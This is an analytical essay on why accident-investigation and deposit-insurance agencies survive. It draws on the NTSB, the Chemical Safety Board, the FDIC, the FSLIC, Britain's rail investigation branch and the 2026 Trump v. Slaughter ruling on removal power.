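On October 5, 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit an express, killing 31 people. At the time, Britain's railway inspectors both enforced safety rules and investigated accidents. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that a separate body investigate accidents. Parliament provided for the Rail Accident Investigation Branch in the Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003, and it began work in October 2005.

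Like the NTSB, the branch has a clear and limited mandate. It must investigate serious rail accidents and try to prevent more of them. The act forbids it to consider or determine blame or liability, but lets it report a cause even if readers are likely to infer blame. It cannot make rules or prosecute anyone. It sends most of its recommendations to the rail regulator, which must make sure the companies concerned consider them and must report back on what those companies did.

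The British arrangements make some NTSB features look less essential. The branch is part of the Department for Transport and has a chief inspector instead of a board. British courts have also been more willing to admit investigators' conclusions as evidence. In 2014 the Court of Appeal allowed a claimant to use a report by the branch's sister body for air accidents in a damages case. An investigation body can therefore operate without an absolute ban on such evidence, though the threat of lawsuits is generally greater in the United States.

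The Rail Accident Investigation Branch was still operating twenty years after it opened, having survived governments led by both main parties. The Strategic Rail Authority, which planned the railways and awarded contracts to run trains, began work in 2001, and Parliament voted to abolish it in 2005. This fits the idea that an institution with a narrow mandate is more likely to last than one with a broad mandate. But the authority also controlled large sums and decisions that ministers wanted back. The branch's steady supply of work could explain its survival equally well, because railways have accidents whoever is in government.

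## A constituency and money of its own

A steady supply of accidents gives an investigation body work under any government, but it does not give the body a constituency, a group that will defend it when a minister wants to save money. A constituency differs from general goodwill in three ways. The group would lose something definite if the body closed, such as a payment, a protection or a service. It has an organisation, with staff who follow the budget and members who write letters. And it can reach the people who decide, usually a few legislators on the committee that writes the relevant law or budget.

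An agency needs more than a large audience to last. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, has more than 429,000 YouTube subscribers and over 76 million views, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB's BP-Husky Safety Video Surpasses 500,000 Views*. Few of those viewers depend on the board for anything, and nobody organises them.

A body has money of its own if its income doesn't require a yearly vote of Congress. The FDIC's income comes from banks, which are also among its main defenders, so its funding and its constituency are hard to separate.

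### Four agencies that Congress tried to close

Shockley (2012), in *Policy Networks and the U.S. Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies*, compared four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s or 1990s. Three ended: the Interstate Commerce Commission, the Office of Technology Assessment, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes. The National Endowment for the Arts, which gives grants to artists and arts organisations, survived. Shockley attributes its survival to its "policy network", the institutions and organisations around it, which had close enough ties to produce political support when Congress threatened the agency.

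The endowment passes all three tests. Theatres, museums and orchestras would lose grants without it. Every state has an arts agency that receives some of its money, and arts organisations often have trustees who know their legislators. This network saved the endowment, but Congress still cut its budget from about $162 million in 1995 to $99 million in 1996. Thirty years later the endowment is still open, but in June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would cut its funding by 35 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026).

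The Office of Technology Assessment had excellent access to Congress, but hardly anyone outside Congress lost anything definite when its studies stopped. Its twelve-member board drew equally on both parties and both chambers, and the office produced more than 750 studies in just over two decades, according to the history site Bunk. In the 1980s many board members also chaired standing committees, according to an interview in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. When Republicans won both chambers in 1994, the office's Democratic allies lost their chairmanships, and Congress defunded it the next year.

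Shockley's explanation fits the other two agencies less well. Large trucking firms and the Teamsters union fought in 1980 to keep the Interstate Commerce Commission's control of trucking, because it shielded them from competition. Most of the big airlines had opposed deregulation for the same reason. These groups lost even though they were rich, organised and well connected. Once Congress had removed the protections, neither industry had much left to defend, and that may have weakened the networks around the two agencies before the agencies were abolished. Anyone who knows which of the four agencies survived may also be inclined to see its network as the strongest.

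### Who defends deposit insurance, and who pays for it

The small banks that wanted deposit insurance in 1933 still have the clearest reason to defend it. Insurance makes a $50,000 deposit as safe in a small-town bank as in the largest bank in the country. Without it, cautious customers would prefer banks they expect the government to rescue. In March 2023, when two large regional banks failed, many customers moved uninsured money to the biggest banks. Small banks have their own trade association, the Independent Community Bankers of America, and nearly every member of Congress has small banks in their district.

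Depositors would lose even more than the banks if deposit insurance were abolished, but they have no comparable organisation. Their influence comes from their numbers, since most voters have a bank account. Nobody has tried to abolish deposit insurance in recent decades, so we can only guess how quickly depositors would organise to defend it.

The banks pay for the insurance through their assessments. The FDIC starts with a bank's average total assets during the quarter and subtracts its average tangible equity, roughly the owners' own stake in the bank. The result is the assessment base. Suppose a small bank has assets of $1.1 billion and tangible equity of $100 million. Its base is $1 billion. Under the schedule that took effect in 2023, the safest small banks start at 5 basis points a year, or 0.05 percent, before some adjustments. At that rate the bank owes

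$1,000,000,000 × 0.0005 ÷ 4 = $125,000

each quarter, or $500,000 a year. A troubled bank of the same size might pay 30 basis points, which comes to $750,000 a quarter.

Banks pay for deposit insurance, but they can recover some of the cost by paying depositors less interest or charging higher fees. In its 1998 history, the FDIC wrote that the public ultimately bears the cost and still seems to think the insurance worthwhile. Some critics call the insurance a subsidy to banks. If they are right, the subsidy helps explain why the industry defends deposit insurance.

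The assessment formula reflects the influence of small banks. Until 2011 the assessment base was a bank's domestic deposits. Small banks paid more relative to their size because they get most of their money from deposits, while large banks also borrow heavily in other ways. Small banks lobbied to change the base to assets minus equity, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 did so. The share of assessments paid by banks with more than $10 billion in assets rose from about 70 to about 80 percent.

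### Two deficits and the failures of 2023

The FDIC subtracts the expected cost of coming failures from the value of its insurance fund, so the fund can fall below zero while the agency still has cash. This happened at the end of 1991, when the fund stood at about −$7 billion after a decade of bank failures. By then the FDIC had raised its premium from 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits in 1989 to 23 cents. That December, Congress let the agency borrow up to $30 billion from the Treasury to cover losses, up from $5 billion, and told it to rebuild the fund within fifteen years.

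The fund recovered in much less time. It was above zero again by 1993 and reached its legal target in 1995. Higher premiums helped, but the FDIC was also lucky. Falling interest rates restored bank profits, and many of the failures for which it had set money aside never happened.

The second deficit was larger, at $20.9 billion at the end of 2009, after the FDIC had reserved $44 billion for future failures. In February 2009 the agency had planned an emergency charge of 20 cents per $100 of deposits. Small banks protested that they were paying for a crisis that large banks had caused. Congress raised the FDIC's Treasury credit line to $100 billion, which let the agency hold less money in reserve, and the agency reduced the charge to 5 basis points of assets minus equity. For a bank with $800 million in deposits and $1 billion in assets minus equity, the change reduced the charge from $1.6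 million to $500,000.

That December the FDIC also made banks prepay three years of assessments, which brought in about $46 billion. The prepayment gave the FDIC enough cash to close failed banks without borrowing from the Treasury, but it did not lift the fund above zero because the FDIC had not yet earned the money. The fund recovered by mid-2011.

In both crises the deficit was small compared with what the banks could pay. The FDIC collected about $5.6 billion in assessments in 1992 and $13.6 billion in 2010, so each deficit equaled one to two years of premiums. A fund that runs out of money can recover if somebody will lend to it and its members can repay the loan, as New York's fund for bank creditors did in the 1840s. After eleven member banks failed within three years, the legislature let the state sell bonds to meet the claims. According to the FDIC, later payments from the surviving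 banks redeemed the bonds, though the state also narrowed the insurance to banknotes.

The FDIC's fund stayed above zero through the bank failures of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank had more than $500 billion in assets between them. The fund fell from $128 billion at the end of 2022 to $116 billion three months later. Regulators had chosen to protect even the uninsured depositors of the first two banks, and the controversy was over who should pay for that. The law required the FDIC to recover the cost from the industry through a special charge. The agency based the charge on each bank's uninsured deposits and exempted the first $5 billion, so only large banking groups, about 110 of them, paid it.

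Income from outside the annual budget does not always protect a body from its own leadership or from a change in the law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 after the financial crisis, draws its money from the Federal Reserve. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter, and in July Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half.

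### The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation

The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) had almost everything that is supposed to make a body last. Congress founded it by statute in 1934 to insure deposits at savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took in savings and lent them as mortgages. It had routine work, a clear mandate and income from premiums. The thrifts also had a powerful trade association, the United States League of Savings Institutions. Congress abolished the corporation in August 1989, in large part because of how the thrifts used their power.

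Thrifts had made fixed-rate mortgages lasting up to thirty years, but savers could withdraw their deposits at short notice. When short-term rates rose above 15 percent around 1980, thrifts had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned. By 1983, closing the insolvent thrifts and paying their depositors would have cost an estimated $25 billion, and the FSLIC had about $6 billion.

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated the thrifts and ran the FSLIC, let most of the insolvent ones stay open in the hope that they would recover. It lowered the capital that thrifts had to hold from 5 to 3 percent of their liabilities, and it let those that sold loans at a loss spread the loss over many years. Congress and several states also allowed thrifts to make riskier investments.

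The owners of an insolvent thrift have a reason to gamble. Suppose the thrift owes insured depositors $1 billion and has assets worth $900 million. If the FSLIC closes it now, the insurer loses $100 million. Suppose instead that the thrift stays open and makes an investment with an even chance of gaining $120 million or losing $200 million. The investment loses $40 million on average, but the owners gain $20 million if it succeeds and lose nothing if it fails, because their stake is already worthless. The insurer pays nothing if the investment succeeds and $300 million if it fails, so its expected loss rises from $100 million to $150 million.

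#### How the industry delayed the rescue

By 1986 the Bank Board needed new capital for the FSLIC so that it could close more thrifts. The Reagan administration proposed to raise $15 billion by selling bonds and repay them with the industry's money. The League argued for about $5 billion. The smaller sum suited both healthy thrifts, which did not want to pay for the failures of others, and insolvent ones, which did not want the insurer to have enough money to close them.

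Jim Wright of Texas, then House majority leader, held up the bill in 1986 while he pressed the Bank Board on behalf of troubled thrift owners in his state. In January 1987 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, declared the FSLIC insolvent by at least $3.8 billion. That August, Congress authorised $10.8 billion, limited how much the FSLIC could raise each year, and told regulators to be lenient with thrifts in depressed regions.

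Some owners worked through individual politicians. In April 1987 five senators who had benefited from Charles Keating's fundraising met the regulators examining his thrift, Lincoln Savings. Lincoln stayed open for two more years, and its failure cost the public more than $2 billion.

The thrifts were only partly to blame. The Reagan administration had resisted hiring more examiners, falling oil prices ruined many borrowers in Texas, and fraud made some failures worse. Closing insolvent thrifts promptly in 1983 would also have cost money. But the industry had fought for delay, which gave those thrifts several more years to lose money.

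By the end of 1988 the FSLIC's deficit had reached about $75 billion. Thrifts were paying roughly $2 billion a year in premiums, so the deficit equalled almost forty years of income. The FDIC's deficits never reached two years of income. This difference explains why Congress let the FDIC rebuild its fund but closed the FSLIC and turned to taxpayers.

Banks that pay for insurance do not always lobby for leniency. In Indiana's mutual guarantee scheme, which ran from 1834 until 1866, each member bank had a seat on the supervisory board, and the board could close any member for insolvency or bad management. No member failed in thirty years, according to the FDIC. Indiana's banks were liable for one another's debts, so they had good reason to want weak members closed. The thrifts of the 1980s had less reason to want weak competitors closed, because they could expect taxpayers to bear much of the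 cost once the losses grew large enough.

The constituency got some of what it wanted, since no insured depositor lost money and the FDIC took over insuring thrift deposits. But once savers had another insurer, they had no reason to care whether the FSLIC survived.

### The Resolution Trust Corporation

The law that abolished the FSLIC also created the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) to close insolvent thrifts and sell their assets. Most of the RTC's money came from taxpayers, and it ran short of funds when Congress became unwilling to provide more. Congress let the RTC's authority to spend money on losses lapse from April 1992 until December 1993, and closures almost stopped.

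The RTC still finished ahead of its original schedule. It closed 747 thrifts with $394 billion in assets, and it sold mortgages, office buildings, land and the contents of executives' offices. The founding law gave it until the end of 1996, but Congress later made the deadline a year earlier, and the RTC closed on December 31, 1995. The FDIC took over its remaining assets and many of its staff, so the closure ended the RTC as a legal entity but did not cut its work short.

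Two FDIC researchers, Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, later put the total cost of the thrift failures from 1986 to 1995 at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion. That is less than the $200 billion figure Flood gave while the cleanup was still under way.

### The people behind the NTSB

The NTSB has no fund like the FDIC's. Congress gave it about $140 million for 2024, and a lapse in appropriations can stop most of its work. During the 35-day government shutdown of 2018–19, it sent most of its employees home and could not begin many new investigations.

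The NTSB's supporters have specific reasons to want it. The pilots' union values an investigator that looks beyond pilot error, which is often the easiest explanation for a crash. Airlines and manufacturers want the public to believe that somebody has found the cause, because a crash at one airline can scare passengers away from the others. An international convention also requires the United States to have some way to investigate accidents involving foreign airlines on its territory, though the investigator need not be the NTSB.

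Since 1996 the NTSB has also had a legal duty to bereaved families. After several crashes in the mid-1990s, relatives complained that airline phone lines were jammed, that they waited a day or more for news, and that they first heard about findings from television. Some learned only afterward that unidentified remains had been buried. In October 1996, three months after the explosion of TWA flight 800 killed 230 people, Congress passed the Aviation Disaster Family Assistance Act.

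After a major airline accident the NTSB must now name an employee as the families' contact with the government, and choose a nonprofit organisation to arrange counselling and other care. It has to let families attend its hearings and brief them before it briefs the press. Airlines must have plans for notifying relatives, consulting them about remains and returning belongings. The act also bars lawyers from approaching families uninvited in the first weeks. In 2008 Congress passed similar rules for passenger rail.

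Some families campaign for years. Relatives of the fifty people who died in the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo in 2009 helped persuade Congress to pass an airline safety law the following year. The law led to a rule that airline copilots must normally have 1,500 hours of flying experience, which the NTSB had not recommended. After the 2025 collision near Washington, victims' families lobbied for the ROTOR Act. The families are organised and hard for politicians to turn away, but they mostly press for safer flying rather than for the NTSB's budget. They have never had to defend the agency against a serious attempt to close it, so nobody knows how much protection they provide.

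### The Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) has had to fight for its survival. Congress authorized it in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, out of frustration that existing agencies were not investigating chemical disasters well enough, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). Like the NTSB, on which it was modeled, the CSB investigates the causes of accidents, issues nonbinding recommendations and does not issue fines. It did not open until January 1998 because it went years without funding. It now has fewer than fifty employees and about $14 million a year, a tenth of the NTSB's budget.

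President Trump has repeatedly tried to close the Chemical Safety Board. Because the law protects the board's existence, he has asked Congress to stop funding it, as Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) explains. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* counts five such requests from 2017 up to the budget for 2026, all of which Congress refused. The budget proposal for 2027 included a sixth.

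The administration argues that the CSB duplicates the work of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Their work does overlap, in that several agencies may investigate the same accident. But Jordan Barab, a former deputy assistant secretary at OSHA, told WTOP News that the other two agencies mainly determine whether a company broke existing rules. The CSB can also examine factors that those rules may not cover, such as tired workers, postponed maintenance or poor communication. After a toxic release killed a worker at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010, the CSB found that poor planning and deferred maintenance had contributed.

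#### Its defenders

The CSB's supporters include the industry it investigates. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association of chemical companies, told Bloomberg Government (*Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*) that it was lobbying the White House and Congress to keep the board. It called the board's reports a valuable resource, though it also praised the president's care with taxpayers' money. Professional bodies also support the board. The American Society of Safety Professionals welcomed the board's budget in *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026). IHMM, a professional institute for people who handle hazardous materials, stressed in *Chemical Safety Board* how much thousands of supporters around the country help its work in Congress.

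These groups are organised and have access, but they would not lose much money if the board closed. A chemical company would lose the board's reports, while a small bank might lose its customers if it had no deposit insurance. Workers have more at stake, since they are usually the first to die in an accident, but most will never work at a plant the CSB investigates.

Industry support also doesn't guarantee that individual companies will cooperate. In November 2023 the board sent five recommendations to the owner of an Ohio resin plant where an explosion had killed one worker and injured eight. The company pleaded guilty to federal charges in September 2026. It still had not answered the board's letters, including one sent nine days after the plea, according to Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion*.

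#### The budget fights of 2026

For the 2026 budget year, Trump requested only enough money to shut the board down. The House proposed $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million. Congress settled on $14 million, and Trump signed the bill on January 23, 2026, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The bill passed by 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, but those margins are weak evidence of support for the CSB because the bill also funded many other agencies. The negotiation over the board's budget is better evidence, because Congress chose a figure close to the Senate's over the House's cut of more than 40 percent.

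The House began the next round with another cut to about $8 million. Then, on May 26, 2026, a tank failed at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed eleven people. The CSB opened an investigation within a day, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. The area's representative, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, sits on the House Appropriations Committee. OPB (2026) reported that she posted a video that Sunday calling for the board to keep its funding. A few days later the committee approved $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026).

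The timing suggests that the disaster and a well-placed representative helped. But Congress had restored most of the money the year before without a disaster in Longview, and might have done so again. Closing the CSB would also save almost nothing, because its budget is small. Its survival counts against the idea that a body needs a rich constituency. Moderate support, a statute and a small budget have been enough so far, although the board has had no real increase since 2023 and inflation has reduced what it can do.

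The CSB was still working in late 2026. In September it published its report on a furnace explosion that caused $95 million in damage at a Shell plant in Pennsylvania (gHale, 2026, *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*). A stopgap law that Trump signed on September 2 funds the government at existing levels until December 11, according to Mondaq's *Washington’s New Deadline*. On November 12, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill that covers the CSB, leaving the two chambers a month to agree on the board's money for the rest of the year or pass another stopgap.

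## Independence from the president and from the agencies under investigation

President Trump has asked Congress to stop funding the Chemical Safety Board, but so far this has not closed it. A president can also act against a board by dismissing its members. Independence, the last of the five candidate causes, is supposed to prevent this. A body can be independent of the organisations whose failures it examines, such as an airline or the regulator that supervises it, or independent of the president, if the law limits his power to dismiss its leaders or close it. The first kind mainly protects the honesty of the body's findings, while people usually credit the second with making the body last.

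The Air Safety Board, founded in 1938 to investigate American air crashes, was independent of both the airlines and the regulator from the start, but it no longer existed by the summer of 1940. The NTSB, by contrast, began inside the same department as the aviation regulator and has lasted almost sixty years.

### The Air Safety Board

From 1926 the Department of Commerce both wrote the safety rules for aviation and investigated crashes. It kept its findings secret until 1931, when a crash in Kansas killed Knute Rockne, the football coach at Notre Dame, and public pressure forced it to publish. In 1935 another airliner crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The department's Bureau of Air Commerce mostly blamed the airline, while a congressional investigation faulted the bureau's own procedures and navigation aids. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident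 Investigation*, Congress concluded that the bureau was reluctant to admit that its rules might have contributed to accidents, and that it worked too closely with airlines and manufacturers to be objective.

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 therefore gave accident investigation to a separate three-member Air Safety Board. The act also created a five-member Civil Aeronautics Authority to regulate aviation, and an administrator. The Air Safety Board could recommend changes to prevent further accidents but could not order them.

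On April 11, 1940, Franklin Roosevelt sent Congress a plan to end the Air Safety Board. *Reorganization Plan No. IV* (1940) moved the board's duties to the Civil Aeronautics Authority, renamed the Authority the Civil Aeronautics Board, and abolished the offices of the Air Safety Board's members, so limits on dismissal could not have saved them. Under the law of the time, a plan took effect unless both houses of Congress objected. The House voted against this one, but the Senate did not, and the Air Safety Board ended on June 30.

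Accounts differ on how long the board operated, partly because they start from different dates. The act became law in June 1938, and the new aviation agencies took over from the Department of Commerce that August. The board therefore existed for about two years but could have investigated accidents for at most 22 months.

#### Roosevelt's reasons

In *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans*, Roosevelt (1940) complained that none of the three aviation agencies had a voice in the cabinet and that friction, particularly within the Air Safety Board, had made their problems worse. Budget officials had studied the arrangement for five months at his request. He also expected to save several high salaries.

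His best argument was that the Air Safety Board was "helpless" to stop an accident from happening again, whereas the Civil Aeronautics Board could act on its own findings by writing safety rules and suspending or revoking licences. The NTSB's long wait for a rule on ADS-B In shows that this was a serious point.

He was less convincing on the new board's independence. He promised the board would control its own staff and submit its own budget. The plan let the board investigate and make rules independently of the secretary of commerce, but put its budgeting and personnel under the secretary's direction.

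#### The protest and the crashes

Opponents of the plan called themselves a "lobby to save lives". Roosevelt replied that groups often favour reorganisation in general until it affects their own interests. Time magazine later reported that airline people had found the old agencies' supervision tough but good, and that the airlines had gone a record 15 months without an accident. The magazine counted four fatal airline accidents in a single flying season after the change.

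One was the crash of a United Air Lines plane near Salt Lake City in November 1940, which killed all ten people on board. The radio beam that guided pilots to the airport had been faulty for about three hours, and none of the four employees assigned to monitor it had noticed. Time treated the Civil Aeronautics Board's report as support for the pilots' claim that the reorganisation had caused some of the accidents.

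The evidence doesn't fully support that claim. Monitoring radio beams had never been the Air Safety Board's job, and four accidents after an unusually good run could have been bad luck. The report also slightly supports Roosevelt's side, because the new board published a 120-page account of how government employees had failed, even though it wrote the safety rules as well as investigating crashes.

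In 1958, after a series of midair collisions, Congress moved the writing of safety rules from the Civil Aeronautics Board to a new Federal Aviation Agency, the forerunner of today's FAA. The board had both written the rules and investigated accidents for 18 years, an arrangement Roosevelt had defended. It continued to investigate accidents until 1967.

### How the NTSB left the Department of Transportation

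Congress placed the NTSB in the Department of Transportation in 1967. Congress meant the board to act independently, but the department also contained the FAA, the regulator that the board's investigators most often criticised.

The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation. Congress reasoned, in words quoted in the NTSB's history, that an agency could investigate properly only if it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. The department operated or regulated much of the transport system, so an honest investigation might find fault with it. Congress had seen the same conflict of interest in the Department of Commerce in the 1930s. The reasons stated in the act concern the structure of government, not interference by any official in a particular investigation.

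In 1972 a cargo door came off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the NTSB recommended changes to the door's locks and to the venting beneath the cabin. The FAA let the manufacturer arrange repairs voluntarily instead of ordering them. In March 1974 a cargo door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. A separate NTSB could not have ordered the repairs either, so the crash is a better argument for a stricter regulator than for a more independent investigator. But it drew Congress's attention to the FAA's failures in the year Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act.

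### Why the second attempt held

The Air Safety Board dealt only with aviation, so it could easily be folded into the aviation regulator. The NTSB had a wider scope, and no single regulator could absorb all of its work. Folding it into the Department of Transportation would have brought back the conflict that Congress had just removed.

The NTSB was also seven years old when it became fully separate, while the Air Safety Board never reached its third year. In the New Deal data, separate bodies led by boards were most at risk when they were young. But a record of good work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If Time magazine is right, the Air Safety Board had an excellent record, and the airlines and pilots who valued it could not save it.

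Congress had also changed. In 1940 the Senate deferred to a president who wanted aviation closer to his cabinet as war spread in Europe. In 1974 Congress acted within months of Richard Nixon's resignation, and it had already limited the president's power to withhold money it had appropriated.

The most important difference is probably the president's power to reorganise agencies by plan. It lapsed in 1973, Jimmy Carter had it again from 1977 to 1981, and the last version expired in 1984. Without it, a president who wants to abolish the NTSB needs both houses to vote for abolition. The Air Safety Board would have survived under that rule, because the House opposed its abolition. The lapse does not fully explain the NTSB's survival, since Carter had the power for four years and left the agency alone. Perhaps no president has cared enough about closing it to try.

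Formal separation may matter less to an investigative body's survival than to its credibility. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch has lasted twenty years inside the transport department, and the Civil Aeronautics Board investigated accidents for 27 years while also regulating the airlines.

### The dismissals of 2025 and 2026

NTSB members serve five-year terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. The law lets the president remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, the vice chairman, a Democrat whom Joe Biden had appointed. Experts told the Associated Press at the time that they could not remember such a firing at the NTSB.

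The White House later said that Trump had acted within his rights and had removed Brown because of his performance. Brown sued. Democracy Forward, a legal group, also filed discrimination claims for him and for Robert Primus of the Surface Transportation Board. Each man had been the only Black member of his board. The White House denied bias.

The second member to be dismissed, Todd Inman, received a notice from the White House personnel office on March 6, 2026, nine days after the Senate confirmed Brown's replacement and briefly filled all five seats. The notice ended his service immediately and gave no reason. Three days later a spokesman cited reports that Inman had drunk on the job, harassed staff, misused government resources and missed at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied all of it and called his dismissal "a political hit job", according to CBS News' *NTSB member who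 responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House*. If true, the allegations would probably have justified removal under the traditional rule, since missing half the meetings looks like neglect of duty.

Inman's politics make a simple partisan motive for his dismissal unlikely. He is a Republican who worked at the Department of Transportation in Trump's first term, and Biden nominated him for a Republican seat with strong support from Republican senators. John Goglia, a former member of the board, told FlightGlobal that presidents do not dismiss members of their own party because doing so admits a mistake in appointing them, but it was Biden who appointed Inman. Inman had also questioned whether ADS-B In was ready while Congress was arguing about it, but nobody has shown that this contributed to his dismissal.

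Inman's term would have run to the end of 2027. The Los Angeles Times' *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* noted that the dismissal left the board with two members from each party once the new member arrived. The dismissal also let Trump nominate a third Republican. In its statement, the NTSB praised its workforce and thanked the president for his "continuing support", but did not defend Inman.

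#### The board in late 2026

The next departure was voluntary, as far as is publicly known. On May 18, 2026, the Senate confirmed Michael Graham, the new vice chairman, for another term that would have run until the end of 2030. In August he announced that he would retire on October 2. *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the announcement gave no reason for the timing. In the NTSB's announcement (2026), Graham thanked Trump for his trust and expressed confidence in the agency.

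His retirement was due to leave the board with three members, the fewest with which it can legally act: Jennifer Homendy, Tom Chapman and John DeLeeuw. Homendy was still chair in November, according to Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*.

The other risk to the board's independence is that a member will be gentle with former colleagues. DeLeeuw, who took Brown's seat, had been a senior safety executive at American Airlines and had coordinated the airline's part in NTSB investigations for more than a decade. Ryan's *Senate Panel Advances DeLeeuw for NTSB Seat* reported that a Senate committee advanced his nomination by 14 votes to 13. He was in a group of nominees, however, and some of the objections were to the process. Homendy had welcomed his nomination. The board needs people who know how airlines work, and Graham had also come from the industry, having worked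 for an aircraft manufacturer.

So far, the dismissals have not visibly softened the board's findings. Eight months after Brown's removal, it put the FAA first in its account of what caused the collision near Washington. In November 2026 the NTSB criticised a New York Times Magazine article that described aviation safety as under strain during Trump's presidency. A sceptic might see that as protecting the administration, though the figures Daleo collected give the agency some support. The NTSB recorded 1,156 accidents in 2025, slightly fewer than the 1,176 in 2024. This evidence cannot show what members leave out of a report because they fear for their jobs.

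### Trump v. Slaughter

For ninety years, the legal basis for independent commissions was *Humphrey's Executor*, a Supreme Court decision about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Roosevelt had dismissed one of its commissioners without giving a legal cause. The court ruled against him in 1935, on the same day it struck down the National Recovery Administration's codes. The court held that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts, so Congress could limit the president's power to remove its members.

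In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners because their service did not fit his priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove those who exercise it for him. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the court counted all three as executive power.

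The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In a second decision that day, *Trump v. Cook*, it voted five to four to stop Trump from dismissing Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook without a hearing and evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court* (2026) quotes Roberts on the nation's tradition of protecting central banking from political interference.

#### The effect on the NTSB and the FDIC

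Neither decision settles whether the president may dismiss NTSB members at will. The *Slaughter* opinion leaves room for offices whose powers are "of an investigative and informative nature" and that may merely help Congress to legislate. That describes most of the NTSB's work. But the opinion also calls investigative powers "quintessentially executive" and treats decisions in individual cases as executive, which could cover the licence appeals that the NTSB hears. A court could rule either way, though the breadth of the opinion favours the president.

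The FDIC has a weaker claim to an exception, because its powers over banks resemble the FTC's powers over other companies. It does not set monetary policy and dates from 1933, so it can hardly rely on the tradition of early central banks that the court cited for the Federal Reserve.

But the ruling may change little at the FDIC, because its board was never very well insulated from the president. The law gives its appointed directors six-year terms but does not expressly limit their removal. Two of the five seats belong to the comptroller of the currency and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whom the president could already dismiss. The comptroller, a Treasury official, has sat on the board since it began, so the FDIC has lasted nine decades with a member of the president's administration among its directors. This is good evidence that a body can survive without strong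 insulation.

The ruling also leaves every agency in place. When the court finds a limit on removal unconstitutional, it usually strikes down that provision and leaves the rest of the law in force. The NTSB and the FDIC would keep their duties, staff and money even if the president could remove any board member at will.

### The case for presidential control

Roberts argues mainly that independent agencies are less accountable to voters. Voters can remove a president whose officials do badly, but they cannot remove a commissioner, and they may not know whom to blame for a decision the president did not control. He adds that independent agencies still face politics, because insulating them from the president tends to increase Congress's influence. He takes this partly from a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.

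The savings and loan crisis supports him on the second point. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board was an independent agency, but its independence did not protect it from members of Congress who intervened for thrift owners.

Another argument, which Roosevelt made in 1940, is that an agency with a defender in the cabinet may find it easier to get its recommendations carried out and its budget approved. A president also needs some way to remove a member who neglects the job, and a long legal fight over each dismissal could leave a small board unable to work.

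Critics dispute both the history and the reach of *Slaughter*. The legal scholar Peter Shane, in The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026), accuses Roberts of using evidence selectively and defining executive power as broadly as anyone could imagine. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion makes no exception for the civil service rules that protect many federal workers, although other precedents do. The status of those protections could matter more to the NTSB than the position of its members, since its staff issue nearly all its reports.

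The accountability argument is also weaker for a body that investigates the government than for one that regulates business. Investigators of the Washington collision criticised the FAA and the Army, which both answer to the president. An investigator who can lose his job for such a finding has a reason to soften it. Voters would then know less about how the president's officials had performed, and would be less able to hold him accountable at elections. The court did not have to weigh this, because the FTC mainly examines private companies.

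### What terms and party balance still protect

A fixed term still helps a member whom the president does not care enough to dismiss. A new president inherits a board that others appointed and must act publicly to change it before the terms run out. The Senate must then confirm any replacement. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) treats this confirmation power as one of the main checks Congress keeps.

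The party limit still prevents a president from filling all five NTSB seats with members of his own party, but it does not require him to fill the seats reserved for others. Of the three members due to remain after Graham's retirement, Homendy and Chapman are Democrats and DeLeeuw is a Republican. Trump could therefore gain a Republican majority by appointing Republicans to the two vacancies, without dismissing anyone else.

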